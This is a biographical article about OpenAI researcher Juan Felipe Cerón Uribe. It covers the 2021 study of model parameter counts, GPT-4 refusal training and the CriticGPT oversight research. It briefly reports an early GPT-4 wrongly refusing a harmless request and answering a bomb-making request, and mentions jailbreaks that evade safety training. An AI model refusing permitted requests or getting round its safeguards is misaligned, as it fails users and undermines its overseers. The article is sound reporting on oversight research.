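# Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe: from counting model parameters to training AI critics at OpenAI

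## Who he is, and the 2021 study of model sizes

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe is an AI researcher known for his work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Public documents connect him with three projects. In 2021 he co-wrote a study of how the size of machine learning models had grown since the 1950s. OpenAI credits him among the contributors to GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. He and five others wrote the company's 2024 paper on CriticGPT, a model that finds errors in computer code.

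The 2021 study is about parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (Our World in Data, 2026) compares them to knobs. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between two of the network's small processing units. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size.

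His work at OpenAI is in a different part of the field, which uses people's judgments to shape what a model does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), contractors, whom OpenAI also calls AI trainers, compare or rate a model's answers. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the first model until the reward model scores its answers highly.

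RLHF works only as far as the contractors can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight covers methods that help people correctly judge AI output that is too hard to judge unaided. One such method is to give the human judge a second model, such as CriticGPT, that points out errors.

Neither the 2021 study nor his profile pages mention his education or any earlier job. The study's byline lists "Juan Felipe Cerón", and only the name connects that author with the OpenAI researcher. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, an account under the name "Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe" gives "AI Safety" as an interest. A second account there, under the same name without the accent, has the handle "juan-openai".

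### How the dataset came about

The study began as a spreadsheet. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish mathematician and computer engineer, started a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. He found that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning, Henshall (2024) recounts in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a *Time* profile. He and Pablo Villalobos, who had first heard him speak at a school talk on AI, spent spare hours going through papers and recording what each model had needed.

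Before the study appeared, Sevilla and Villalobos publicly asked for help collecting data. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, Sevilla wrote that they had more than 100 entries, to their knowledge already the largest collection of its kind. They wanted one system per year from 2000 to 2020 in each main domain. They asked volunteers for an hour a week, and the only qualification was being able to work out the parameter count of an image-recognition network from a description of its architecture. Sevilla conceded that size was "hardly the most important metric", but it was easy to estimate. A reader who knows a network's layers can add up the parameters in each. For example, a layer that connects 1,000 units to 500 others has 500,000 weights, plus 500 adjustable constants if the designers include them. The amount of computation used in training ("training compute") is harder to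 estimate because it depends on the hardware and on how long the training ran.

Only Sevilla and Villalobos are named in the call for data. Cerón was the third author of the finished article, *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which was posted on June 19, 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In it, the three authors thank effective altruists in Spain for giving projects like this a place to start. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to find out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a major risk. Sevilla also announced the dataset on the movement's forum and invited more people to join. He said the work involved attending weekly meetings, reading assigned papers and typing figures into a spreadsheet.

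The published dataset covers 139 systems. The earliest dates from 1952, and only 25 date from before 2000. Most are neural networks, though the authors also included statistical models and other older designs. They concentrated on systems for vision, language and games. They included systems they considered notable, a judgment they called subjective. They based this judgment on citations (more than 1,000), prizes such as paper-of-the-year awards, and whether later work treated the system as seminal. Where a paper described one model in several sizes, they usually recorded the main version or the largest.

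They acknowledged the sample's weaknesses. It favors academic papers over commercial systems, recent work over old, English over other languages, and systems that the three of them found interesting or impressive. It includes little on speech recognition, recommender systems and self-driving cars. After reading hundreds of technical papers, they thought it "quite likely" that they had made mistakes, and they offered $5 for each error found or system added, up to $600 in all.

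One of these biases came from the authors' tendency to include papers that stated their parameter counts prominently. Those papers often set out to test how large a model could be, and such tests were more common in the late 2010s than before. Together with the habit of recording the largest version of each model, this would make recent growth look faster than it was for ordinary models. Parameter counts are also not directly comparable across all types of model. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on any given input, so its builders can reach a huge count while using far less computation per parameter.

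### Two findings, and two sets of numbers

The authors claimed "weak support" for two hypotheses. The first is that model sizes grew without a visible break in any domain through 2011–2012, when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off. The second is that language models broke from their earlier trend somewhere between 2016 and 2018 and grew much faster afterwards.

The article gives two sets of doubling times, one in its summary and one in its body, where the authors estimated the slopes by eye. The yearly rates in brackets are growth factors, calculated as 2^(12/T), where T is the doubling time in months.

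| Part of the article | Before the break | Language models after it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | about 18 months (1.6 times a year) | 4 to 8 months (8 to 2.8 times a year) |
| Body, by eye | 18 to 24 months (1.6 to 1.4 times a year) | 3 to 5 months (16 to 5.3 times a year) |

The body also repeats the 4-to-8-month range elsewhere. The inconsistency probably comes from a correction. The plotting software had fitted an exponential curve to the raw counts, which let the few largest models dominate the fit. A straight line fitted to the logarithms would have weighted the points more evenly. After a reader pointed out the odd trend lines, the authors redrew them and revised their by-eye estimates, and one set of figures may be left over from the earlier version.

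The estimates imply very different growth over three years. A doubling time of 8 months makes models about 23 times bigger, and one of 3 months makes them about 4,100 times bigger. But growth speeds up in every version of the analysis, and even the slowest rate after the break is well above the fastest rate before it. The speedup is therefore more certain than its exact size, which 139 data points are too few to establish.

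The authors were also surprised to find that game-playing systems were smaller than vision systems, since playing games seems complicated. Language models were already big before deep learning, because older translation systems and word representations needed more parameters as their vocabularies grew. The largest model was a Facebook recommender system with 12 trillion parameters.

### What a parameter count can show about deep learning

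Based on the first finding, the authors suggested that deep learning succeeded because neural networks had been improving steadily and overtook the other methods around 2011–2012, not because of an algorithmic improvement.

The data count against the idea that networks won because they suddenly became much bigger. They have little bearing on whether algorithms suddenly improved, because a better training method can raise a network's accuracy without changing its size. One would therefore expect a smooth curve of sizes with or without an algorithmic leap. Detecting a leap would require comparing the error rates of methods from 2009 and 2013, given the same images and the same amount of computation.

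Other inputs could also have jumped, such as the amount of training data or the computation from longer training on faster chips, and a parameter count measures neither. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, gave researchers over a million training images. Deep learning had its famous success in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go in 2017, had fewer parameters than AlexNet, but its training took tens of thousands of times more computation.

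Sevilla, Villalobos and four new colleagues collected the missing compute figures within a year. In their February 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which Cerón did not co-author, they found a clear break at around 2010. Training compute had doubled roughly every 20 months until then and doubled roughly every 6 months afterwards. They also saw a separate trend of very large training runs begin in late 2015. Deep learning's arrival therefore did coincide with a sharp change in training compute, which the 2021 dataset did not include, and the 2021 study's phrase "natural continuation of existing tendencies" looks too strong. The compute figures still do not show whether researchers succeeded because they used more compute, or used more because the first successes had convinced them it was worthwhile.

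The article is similarly loose about its second finding. Its summary says the returns to scale "must have increased" for language models, meaning that extra size began to improve performance more. But under open questions, the article says the cause may have been purely social, with people noticing the advantages of larger models and starting to build them. It also mentions the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as another possible cause. Parameter counts cannot separate these explanations either, since all of them predict the same upward bend.

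### The parameter gap

A year later the dataset had grown to 238 models, and Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) analyzed it again in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*. Cerón is not an author, but they cite the 2021 article as the source of their data. This time they fitted the trends statistically, and they again found that growth had accelerated. Across all domains, model size doubled every 39.1 months from 1952 to 2018 (growing by a factor of 1.2 a year) and every 4.2 months from 2018 to 2022 (a factor of 7.2 a year). The pre-2018 rate is much slower than the 2021 estimate of a doubling every 18 to 24 months, partly because it includes models from the 1950s onward, while the 2021 estimate was made by eye from data starting in 2000.

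Since 2020, researchers had published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but hardly any in between. When Villalobos and colleagues separated the two groups, they found that the size of the 102 smaller models after 2018 doubled every 8 months, while the 27 larger models showed no growth.

They used a simulation to test whether chance could have produced the gap. They assumed that model sizes follow an exponential trend with random scatter, drew 238 artificial models from that distribution, and measured the widest gap, repeating the process 10,000 times. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000, though 10,000 runs are too few to establish so small a probability by counting alone. For language models alone, the probability was 2 percent, which is weaker evidence but still suggestive.

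They favored two explanations. The first is that a single machine with 8 or 16 graphics processors can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Beyond that, engineers must split the model across machines, which takes a fixed amount of engineering work that is worthwhile only for much bigger models. But the practitioners they wrote to had not named this as a major factor. The second explanation, which they thought the evidence supported best, is about the influence of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was ten times larger than any language model before it. Those who wanted to beat it built something at least as big, and everyone else worked on cheaper models for other purposes.

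### From volunteers to Epoch AI

The group behind the spreadsheet became Epoch AI. In *Making sense of AI*, Epoch dates its beginnings to 2021, when volunteers started collecting data on machine learning models. The compute paper of early 2022 brought them attention, Sevilla found donors, and in April 2022 the group founded Epoch as a nonprofit research institute. Neither Epoch's short history nor Henshall's profile mentions Cerón. But the article he co-wrote is part of that history, because Epoch describes its main database as building on the dataset "we first introduced in 2021" in *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning database*. That database now covers more than 3,700 models, according to Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence parameter count*.

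Model size later stopped being the main measure of scale. By 2024 Sevilla considered training compute the best measure, as he told Daniel Filan (2024) in *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview for a podcast on AI risk. He also complained that leading laboratories had become reluctant to share details of their models. This removed one reason for counting parameters, which was that papers reported them or made them easy to work out.

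The growth described in the 2021 article slowed sharply soon after it appeared. According to the market research firm Omdia, the parameter counts of frontier models, the most capable of their time, grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 but have risen by only about 5 percent a year since then (Cyprus Mail, *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum*, 2026). If model sizes had kept doubling even as slowly as every 8 months, models would have become about 150 times larger between June 2021 and April 2026.

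Growth in between was less steady than an average suggests. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, a newsletter for Epoch, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times GPT-3, and its successor GPT-4o at about 200 billion. OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's size, so Erdil inferred it from the price and speed at which the company served the model, and warned that his estimate could be off by a factor of two. One reason he gave for the decline was that millions of people were now using these models, so it made sense to train smaller ones, which are cheaper to run, on more text. Another was that newer research had shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. He expected the decline to end, and gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

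Epoch's more recent figures show that the extra computation has gone more into training data than into parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that, in language models anyone can download, the ratio of training data to active parameters (those that work on a given input) has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, for 70 billion parameters, about 214 for each, according to Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*. The training compute of frontier language models is growing 5 times a year, or doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* as of November 2026.

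These two rates can be used to estimate how fast models grow in size. Training compute is about proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens. If compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and tokens per parameter by a factor of 3.1, then parameters grow by the square root of 5/3.1, or about 1.3 times a year, and training data by almost 4 times. The estimate is loose because the compute rate is for frontier models and the data rate is for downloadable ones, but the parameter growth is far below the 2.8 to 8 times a year in the 2021 article's summary.

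## Work on ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

Cerón was working on OpenAI's models by November 30, 2022, the day the company released ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) listed "Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe" seventh among the people it thanked at the end of its announcement. The announcement gives no start dates, so he may have joined well before then.

His role is hard to infer from his place in the list. John Schulman and Barret Zoph come first, followed by ten names, including his, in alphabetical order by first name, after which the pattern breaks. The first twelve people may have been the closest to the project, but OpenAI does not explain the order.

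The only source for his job title is secondhand. AMiner, a research-data platform, gives it as "Research Engineer" in its *ChatGPT team background research report* (2023), a Chinese study of the 87 people on the list. AMiner compiled the study from public information in February 2023 and does not state where it found each title. Its copy of the list also confirms that his name was there within three months of the launch.

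In a letter from November 2023, OpenAI employees threatened to resign unless the board members who had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, stepped down. Cerón is not among the 505 signatories of one version. His absence does not show that he had left the company, because Jan Leike, who was co-leading the superalignment team at the time, is not on that version either.

### Training ChatGPT

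OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with data from InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, and trained the new model to imitate them. It then trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning.

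OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions. It also said, in discussing factual errors, that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Both problems came up again in the work on GPT-4, where Cerón's contributions are documented much more fully.

### Five credits on GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) list "Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe" under five headings. OpenAI does not define the headings, so the right-hand column of this table matches them with work described elsewhere in the report.

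| Heading | People listed | Work of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset contributions | 39 | Gathering requests to train on, examples of good answers, and rankings of answers |
| Data infrastructure | 25 | Building the software that collects and processes this data, including filters that keep sensitive text out of ordinary rating tasks |
| Model safety | 26 | Training the model to respond acceptably to harmful and sensitive requests |
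| Refusals | 14 | Training the model to decline some requests, in a chosen style, and to answer others |
| ChatGPT evaluations | 9 | Comparing GPT-4's answers with those of the models behind ChatGPT |

The match is loosest for the last heading. A likely candidate is a test on 5,214 prompts that people sent to ChatGPT or OpenAI's service for developers. Human raters, who did not know which model wrote which answer, preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 percent of the prompts. OpenAI does not say who ran the test.

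Cerón is not one of the "core contributors", whom OpenAI lists separately and mostly with a specific role. Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang, for example, were the co-leads for refusals and model safety. All the lists are alphabetical by surname, which is why Cerón comes first under both refusals and ChatGPT evaluations. The credits don't show how much of the work he did.

The data work is also hard to describe in detail because OpenAI withheld information on how it built its datasets. It withheld GPT-4's parameter count too, citing competition and safety, but was more open about refusals.

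### Training GPT-4 to refuse

OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4's release in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It removed some erotic text from the model's initial training data but shaped the model's behavior mainly after that training, in several steps.

As with ChatGPT, contractors first wrote demonstrations and then ranked GPT-4's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. OpenAI could instruct the contractors to favor refusals for certain classes of request. For the reinforcement learning, it used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes training more stable by limiting how much the model's behavior can change in one update.

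According to OpenAI, this made its models much safer, but they still answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. An early version of GPT-4 responded to a question about how to create a bomb with an overview that began with choosing a target. An early version also refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". OpenAI attributed some of these errors to gaps in the contractors' instructions. When the instructions do not cover a kind of request, contractors have to guess, and the reward model learns to predict their guesses.

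OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward, which it called a rule-based reward model. Despite the name, this is GPT-4 itself, working as a classifier. It receives an answer, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the request. It then picks the category in the rubric that fits the answer. OpenAI did not train it specially for this task and relied on the written instructions alone. In the report's simplest example, the rubric has four categories:

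- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer containing disallowed content
- a safe answer that is not a refusal

The real rubrics were more detailed, and OpenAI wrote several for different kinds of content. The published sample, which deals partly with extremism, has three yes-or-no questions about the answer and a long list of lettered options. One option covers only answers that apologize and say the model can't comply, without giving reasons or mentioning safety or the law. Such narrow categories let OpenAI control how the model worded a refusal as well as whether it refused. The classifier has to give its chosen letter before explaining it. Because language models write their output in order, the explanation cannot influence the choice, though it can help a person check the result.

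Whether GPT-4 is rewarded for a category of response depends on the request. When asked "How can I create a bomb?", an example from the report, it is rewarded for refusing in the desired style but not for listing materials and steps. If asked "How can I create a bath bomb?", an invented example, it would be rewarded for giving a recipe with baking soda and citric acid but not for refusing. A model would miss one of these rewards if it always answered or if it refused every request containing the word "bomb".

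To produce harmless requests of this kind, OpenAI had its models rewrite requests for disallowed content into "boundary prompts", which were as similar as possible to the originals but asked for nothing disallowed. It then used the classifier to make sure that GPT-4 was not refusing them. The original requests came mainly from users who had consented to this use, and OpenAI's models and human reviewers sorted them by type of content. Others came from red teamers, who test a model by trying to make it misbehave, from models, and from existing datasets.

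The new reward could conflict with the old one, since the reward model might still prefer a detailed answer to a refusal. A simplified formula shows the problem:

total reward = reward model's score + w × classifier's score

Here w is the weight given to the classifier. Suppose the reward model gives 2 points to bomb-making instructions and 0.5 to a refusal, while the classifier gives −1 to the instructions and +1 to the refusal. The totals are then 2 − w for the instructions and 0.5 + w for the refusal, so the refusal scores higher only if w is greater than 0.75. These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish its own, but it reported that it computed weights that would overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences and rewrote some of the conflicting data used to train the reward model.

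Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces, so a model that never refuses in the desired style is never rewarded for doing so. OpenAI therefore added artificial examples of such refusals to the initial demonstrations.

People write the classifier's rubric once, and GPT-4 applies it to as many answers as training requires. Previously, a contractor had to rank examples of each kind. The new method is cheaper and more consistent, but any mistake in the rubric carries over into training. It works well for refusals because they are easy to recognize. Finding a subtle bug in a long program is much harder, for people as well as models, and Cerón and his co-authors took up that problem with CriticGPT.

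OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to look for errors in its own answers. When an answer was supposed to rely only on a supplied text, GPT-4 wrote the answer, listed any invented claims, and rewrote it without them. It then checked the new version and could repeat the process up to five times. If the check found no more invented claims, OpenAI used the original and corrected answers as a pair to train the reward model. The quality of these pairs depends on how well GPT-4 can detect claims it has invented. OpenAI does not say whether Cerón took part in this work.

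### Safety results and jailbreaks

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 had answered 50 out of 100 such requests, for example, GPT-4 would have answered 9. On sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm, GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies 29 percent more often. OpenAI also tested both models on RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5.

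These figures don't measure how much the classifier contributed, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Comparing GPT-4 trained with and without the classifier would have been more informative. OpenAI wrote that the full set of measures had made GPT-4 safer than versions without them, but its headline figures compared GPT-4 only with GPT-3.5. The company also acknowledged that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from a US point of view.

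Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, still worked on GPT-4, although OpenAI had made it more robust by asking contractors to try to defeat the safeguards and training the model on their rankings of the results. One jailbreak method used the system message, the instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation. Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond but does not remove its ability to produce harmful content. OpenAI therefore also monitored how people used its models, and it could warn, suspend or ban those who repeatedly broke its rules.

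OpenAI has since shifted its attention from whether a request is harmful to whether the answer is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used for GPT-5, in which the reward is an answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer therefore scores zero, but a safe partial answer can still score well. OpenAI worked further on resistance to jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained it to be able to apply stricter limits to users who may pose a high risk.

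## CriticGPT and the superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

Cerón's next documented project came out of OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date. It planned to build an AI roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher to do much of the work, and to use scalable oversight as one of the methods for training it. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it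 never got anything close to the promised computing power. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", while OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper on CriticGPT, appeared about six weeks later. It describes the project as joint work of the superalignment team's scalable oversight group, which is the main evidence that Cerón belonged to the team. A note marks the first five authors as equal contributors: Nat McAleese, Michael Pokorny, Cerón, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and Maja Trębacz. The sixth author, Leike, managed the wider team and suggested working with code and planted bugs. In its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI listed only McAleese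 and Trębacz as authors and thanked Cerón and six others in the acknowledgments.

According to the paper's description of each author's part, Cerón ran much of the data collection from contractors and built the procedure for planting bugs that critics would miss. He also proposed how to use naturally occurring bugs to test people who had a critic's help, set up a test on competition programming problems, and wrote a substantial share of the paper.

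### From summaries to code

OpenAI had tried critics before, on summaries of short texts. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people who saw eight model-written critiques of a model-written summary found 50 percent more flaws than people who saw none. When a writer had hidden a flaw in a summary, the critiques raised the share of people who spotted it from 27 to 45 percent. This was an easy test, because people can check a summary in about ten minutes and already do it well.

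Code is harder to check. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued that critics should help because confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Measuring whether critics help is difficult, since there may be nobody who knows what the errors are on a hard task. Leike proposed deliberately adding a flaw to a real response and testing whether reviewers find it with and without assistance. The CriticGPT team used planted flaws for training as well as testing.

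### A critique of a file-path check

CriticGPT receives a question and an answer, then writes a critique that quotes passages from the answer and comments on each one. In OpenAI's example, the task is to write a Python function that opens only files inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code finds the file's full path and checks that it starts with the characters "/safedir".

CriticGPT quoted that line and called it insecure. A file in `/safedir_old`, for example, would pass the check because its path also starts with `/safedir`. The comment also mentioned symlinks, which are directory entries that point to another location. A symlink inside `/safedir` could lead to a file outside it. CriticGPT recommended the function `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names, or "a more robust method". The function fixes the problem with similar names but not the one with symlinks,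 because ChatGPT's code does not follow symlinks when it works out the path.

The rest of the critique was weaker. For instance, CriticGPT criticized the function for opening files only for reading, though the task required nothing more. The paper acknowledges that CriticGPT overstated the severity of some issues in this example.

### Tampering and training

Most of the training data came from requests and answers that OpenAI had already collected for RLHF. The researchers selected answers that were at least half Python and kept the largest block of code from each.

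Contractors then inserted a subtle bug into the code and described it as if they had found it during review. In the paper's illustration, the original code creates n separate empty lists with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and the contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`. The new version looks equivalent but produces n references to a single list, so a change made through one shows up in all the others.

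The contractors also had to make sure the bug was hard to find. They ran a critic on the altered code three times, and it was supposed to miss the bug at least once. Cerón implemented this adversarial tampering. The researchers did not enforce the rule strictly, but found it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for themselves and for the models. They updated the contractors' critic twice, so some bugs had to get past ChatGPT and others past an early CriticGPT.

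Tampering is a lot of work, but it makes critiques easier to judge. A contractor who reads a critique of unaltered code may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is correct or whether the critique has missed something important. Many unaltered answers have no serious error to find. With a planted bug, the contractor knows about at least one real error. Contractors agreed with one another more often on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained without tampered code did much worse, although this was checked only with automated ratings from GPT-4.

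After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- whether it pointed out the planted bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained a hallucinated bug
- how concise it was
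- how good it was overall

A single score would have hidden useful information, because a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim may be more helpful than one that makes two correct but trivial points.

The authors do not state how many answers they used, but dividing their token totals by the average lengths gives about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. By this estimate, about 56% of the answers were tampered with, which is less than the "large majority" they describe.

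The remaining steps were ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on all these comparisons plus as much ChatGPT data as their available computing power allowed, then trained the critic against it with proximal policy optimization, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same version of the underlying model and had similar training, so the effect of the critique data is easier to see.

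### Searching for a more thorough critique

Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. It made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but also left out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. To get longer critiques without retraining the model, Trębacz devised a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search:

1. The software inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage of code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
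2. The reward model scores them, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software opens a new quotation at the end of each of these two, and the critic writes four continuations of each, making eight.
4. Scoring and continuing go on until there have been four rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, so the total is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28. From these, the software picks the critique with the highest value of

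reward model's score + b × number of highlighted passages

where b is a bonus for length that the developers can set. Here is how it works for two invented critiques:

| Critique | Reward model's score | Highlighted passages | Total if b = 0.1 | Total if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Long | 0.4 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The short critique wins with the smaller bonus and the long one with the larger, and the choice switches at b = 0.2.

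Each extra comment in a critique may catch a real bug or report one that does not exist. If every comment had an independent 15 percent chance of being false, a critique with two comments would contain at least one false claim 28 percent of the time, and a critique with five would do so 56 percent of the time. The researchers tried four bonuses, and their standard version of CriticGPT highlights four passages on average. They did not know which balance was best for RLHF, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each setting. Trębacz's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* describes the same trade-off in a code reviewer that OpenAI deployed later.

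### Models against contractors

For comparison, contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. They could also decline tasks, and did so 4 percent of the time.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. Since ChatGPT also beat the contractors, CriticGPT's special training explains only part of the models' lead. The paper suggests that contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes did not know the Python libraries involved and some bugs were very hard to spot. It adds that it was "surely possible" to find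 people who could outperform the models.

The test put the models at a disadvantage because contractors had chosen bugs that critics tended to miss, but it also favored CriticGPT, which had trained on thousands of bugs of the same kind.

McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes, up to that of GPT-4, to compare the benefit of critique training with that of a bigger model. They measured how often each critic missed a planted bug. From the trend for ChatGPT, they estimated that to match even CriticGPT without the search, it would need about 30 times as much compute in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They called the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT.

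They also revisited a finding from OpenAI's work on summaries, where models were better at recognizing a flawed answer than at explaining what was wrong with it. They trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time, so a classifier's output is a poor measure of what a critic can find.

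### Naturally occurring bugs and the 63 percent figure

The second test set contained errors that ChatGPT itself had made and a contractor had already caught. Raters compared critiques of this code without knowing who or what had written them, and nobody rated their own critiques.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT or contractors | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
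| Contractors with CriticGPT or contractors alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

In the paper's abstract, the authors report that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. In its announcement, OpenAI gave 63 percent as the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's. Both statements are correct, because the two results, 62.8 and 62.7 percent, round to 63. The intervals are narrower than the usual 95 percent ones, but even at twice the width, all three would stay above 50 percent.

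Contractors working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than the contractors' unaided ones. The contractors' main contribution was therefore to remove false or trivial complaints.

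### Errors in "flawless" answers

The researchers also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6 percent of the time.

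The 24 percent and the 6 percent are shares of different groups of answers, so they do not show that CriticGPT made people four times as good at finding errors. The first is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the second is a share of "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged 250 out of 1,000 answers and contractors confirmed a serious problem in 24 percent of those, they would have found 60 flawed answers, or 6 percent of the 1,000. A second contractor would have marked down the same proportion without any help. The paper does not report what share CriticGPT flagged. The reviewers' task was also different, because a confident critique can persuade someone to lower a rating by mistake. A fairer test would have had contractors re-rate the same flagged answers with and without the critiques.

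Still, the experiment found hundreds of errors that the first contractor had missed, and it suggests that a critic trained on code can help with other kinds of answers. It also shows that a critic can help reviewers focus on the answers most likely to contain errors.

### The competition problems

Cerón set up the test that produced the least favorable result. Competition programming problems come with automatic tests, so the researchers could be sure which solutions were correct. They had ChatGPT attempt hard problems repeatedly until they had pairs of solutions in which one passed and the other failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

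The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspected this was because they had used a lot of computation to find the solutions and very little to write the critiques, which failed to identify the bugs. They had also used an early critic without the search, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better. But this was the only experiment that directly measured whether critiques help people choose the right answer, which critiques must do to be useful in RLHF. The more favorable results are based on contractors' opinions of critiques or on whether critiques mention a known bug.

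### The authors' limits and their view of oversight

The code in these experiments was short. Tampered answers averaged about 400 tokens, and none of the tasks required navigating a project with many files. The experiments also did not cover complex bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to point out in a single comment.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" describes the difference between planted and natural bugs as an important weakness. Planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. The natural bugs tended to be easier to find, since a person had already caught every one of them. Neither set represents the natural errors that people overlook, where a critic would be most useful. The paper suggests training models to plant the bugs, in the hope that these would look more like a model's usual mistakes.

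CriticGPT also still hallucinated bugs at a rate the CriticGPT paper describes as "quite high", and OpenAI reported that contractors sometimes made mistakes after reading about them.

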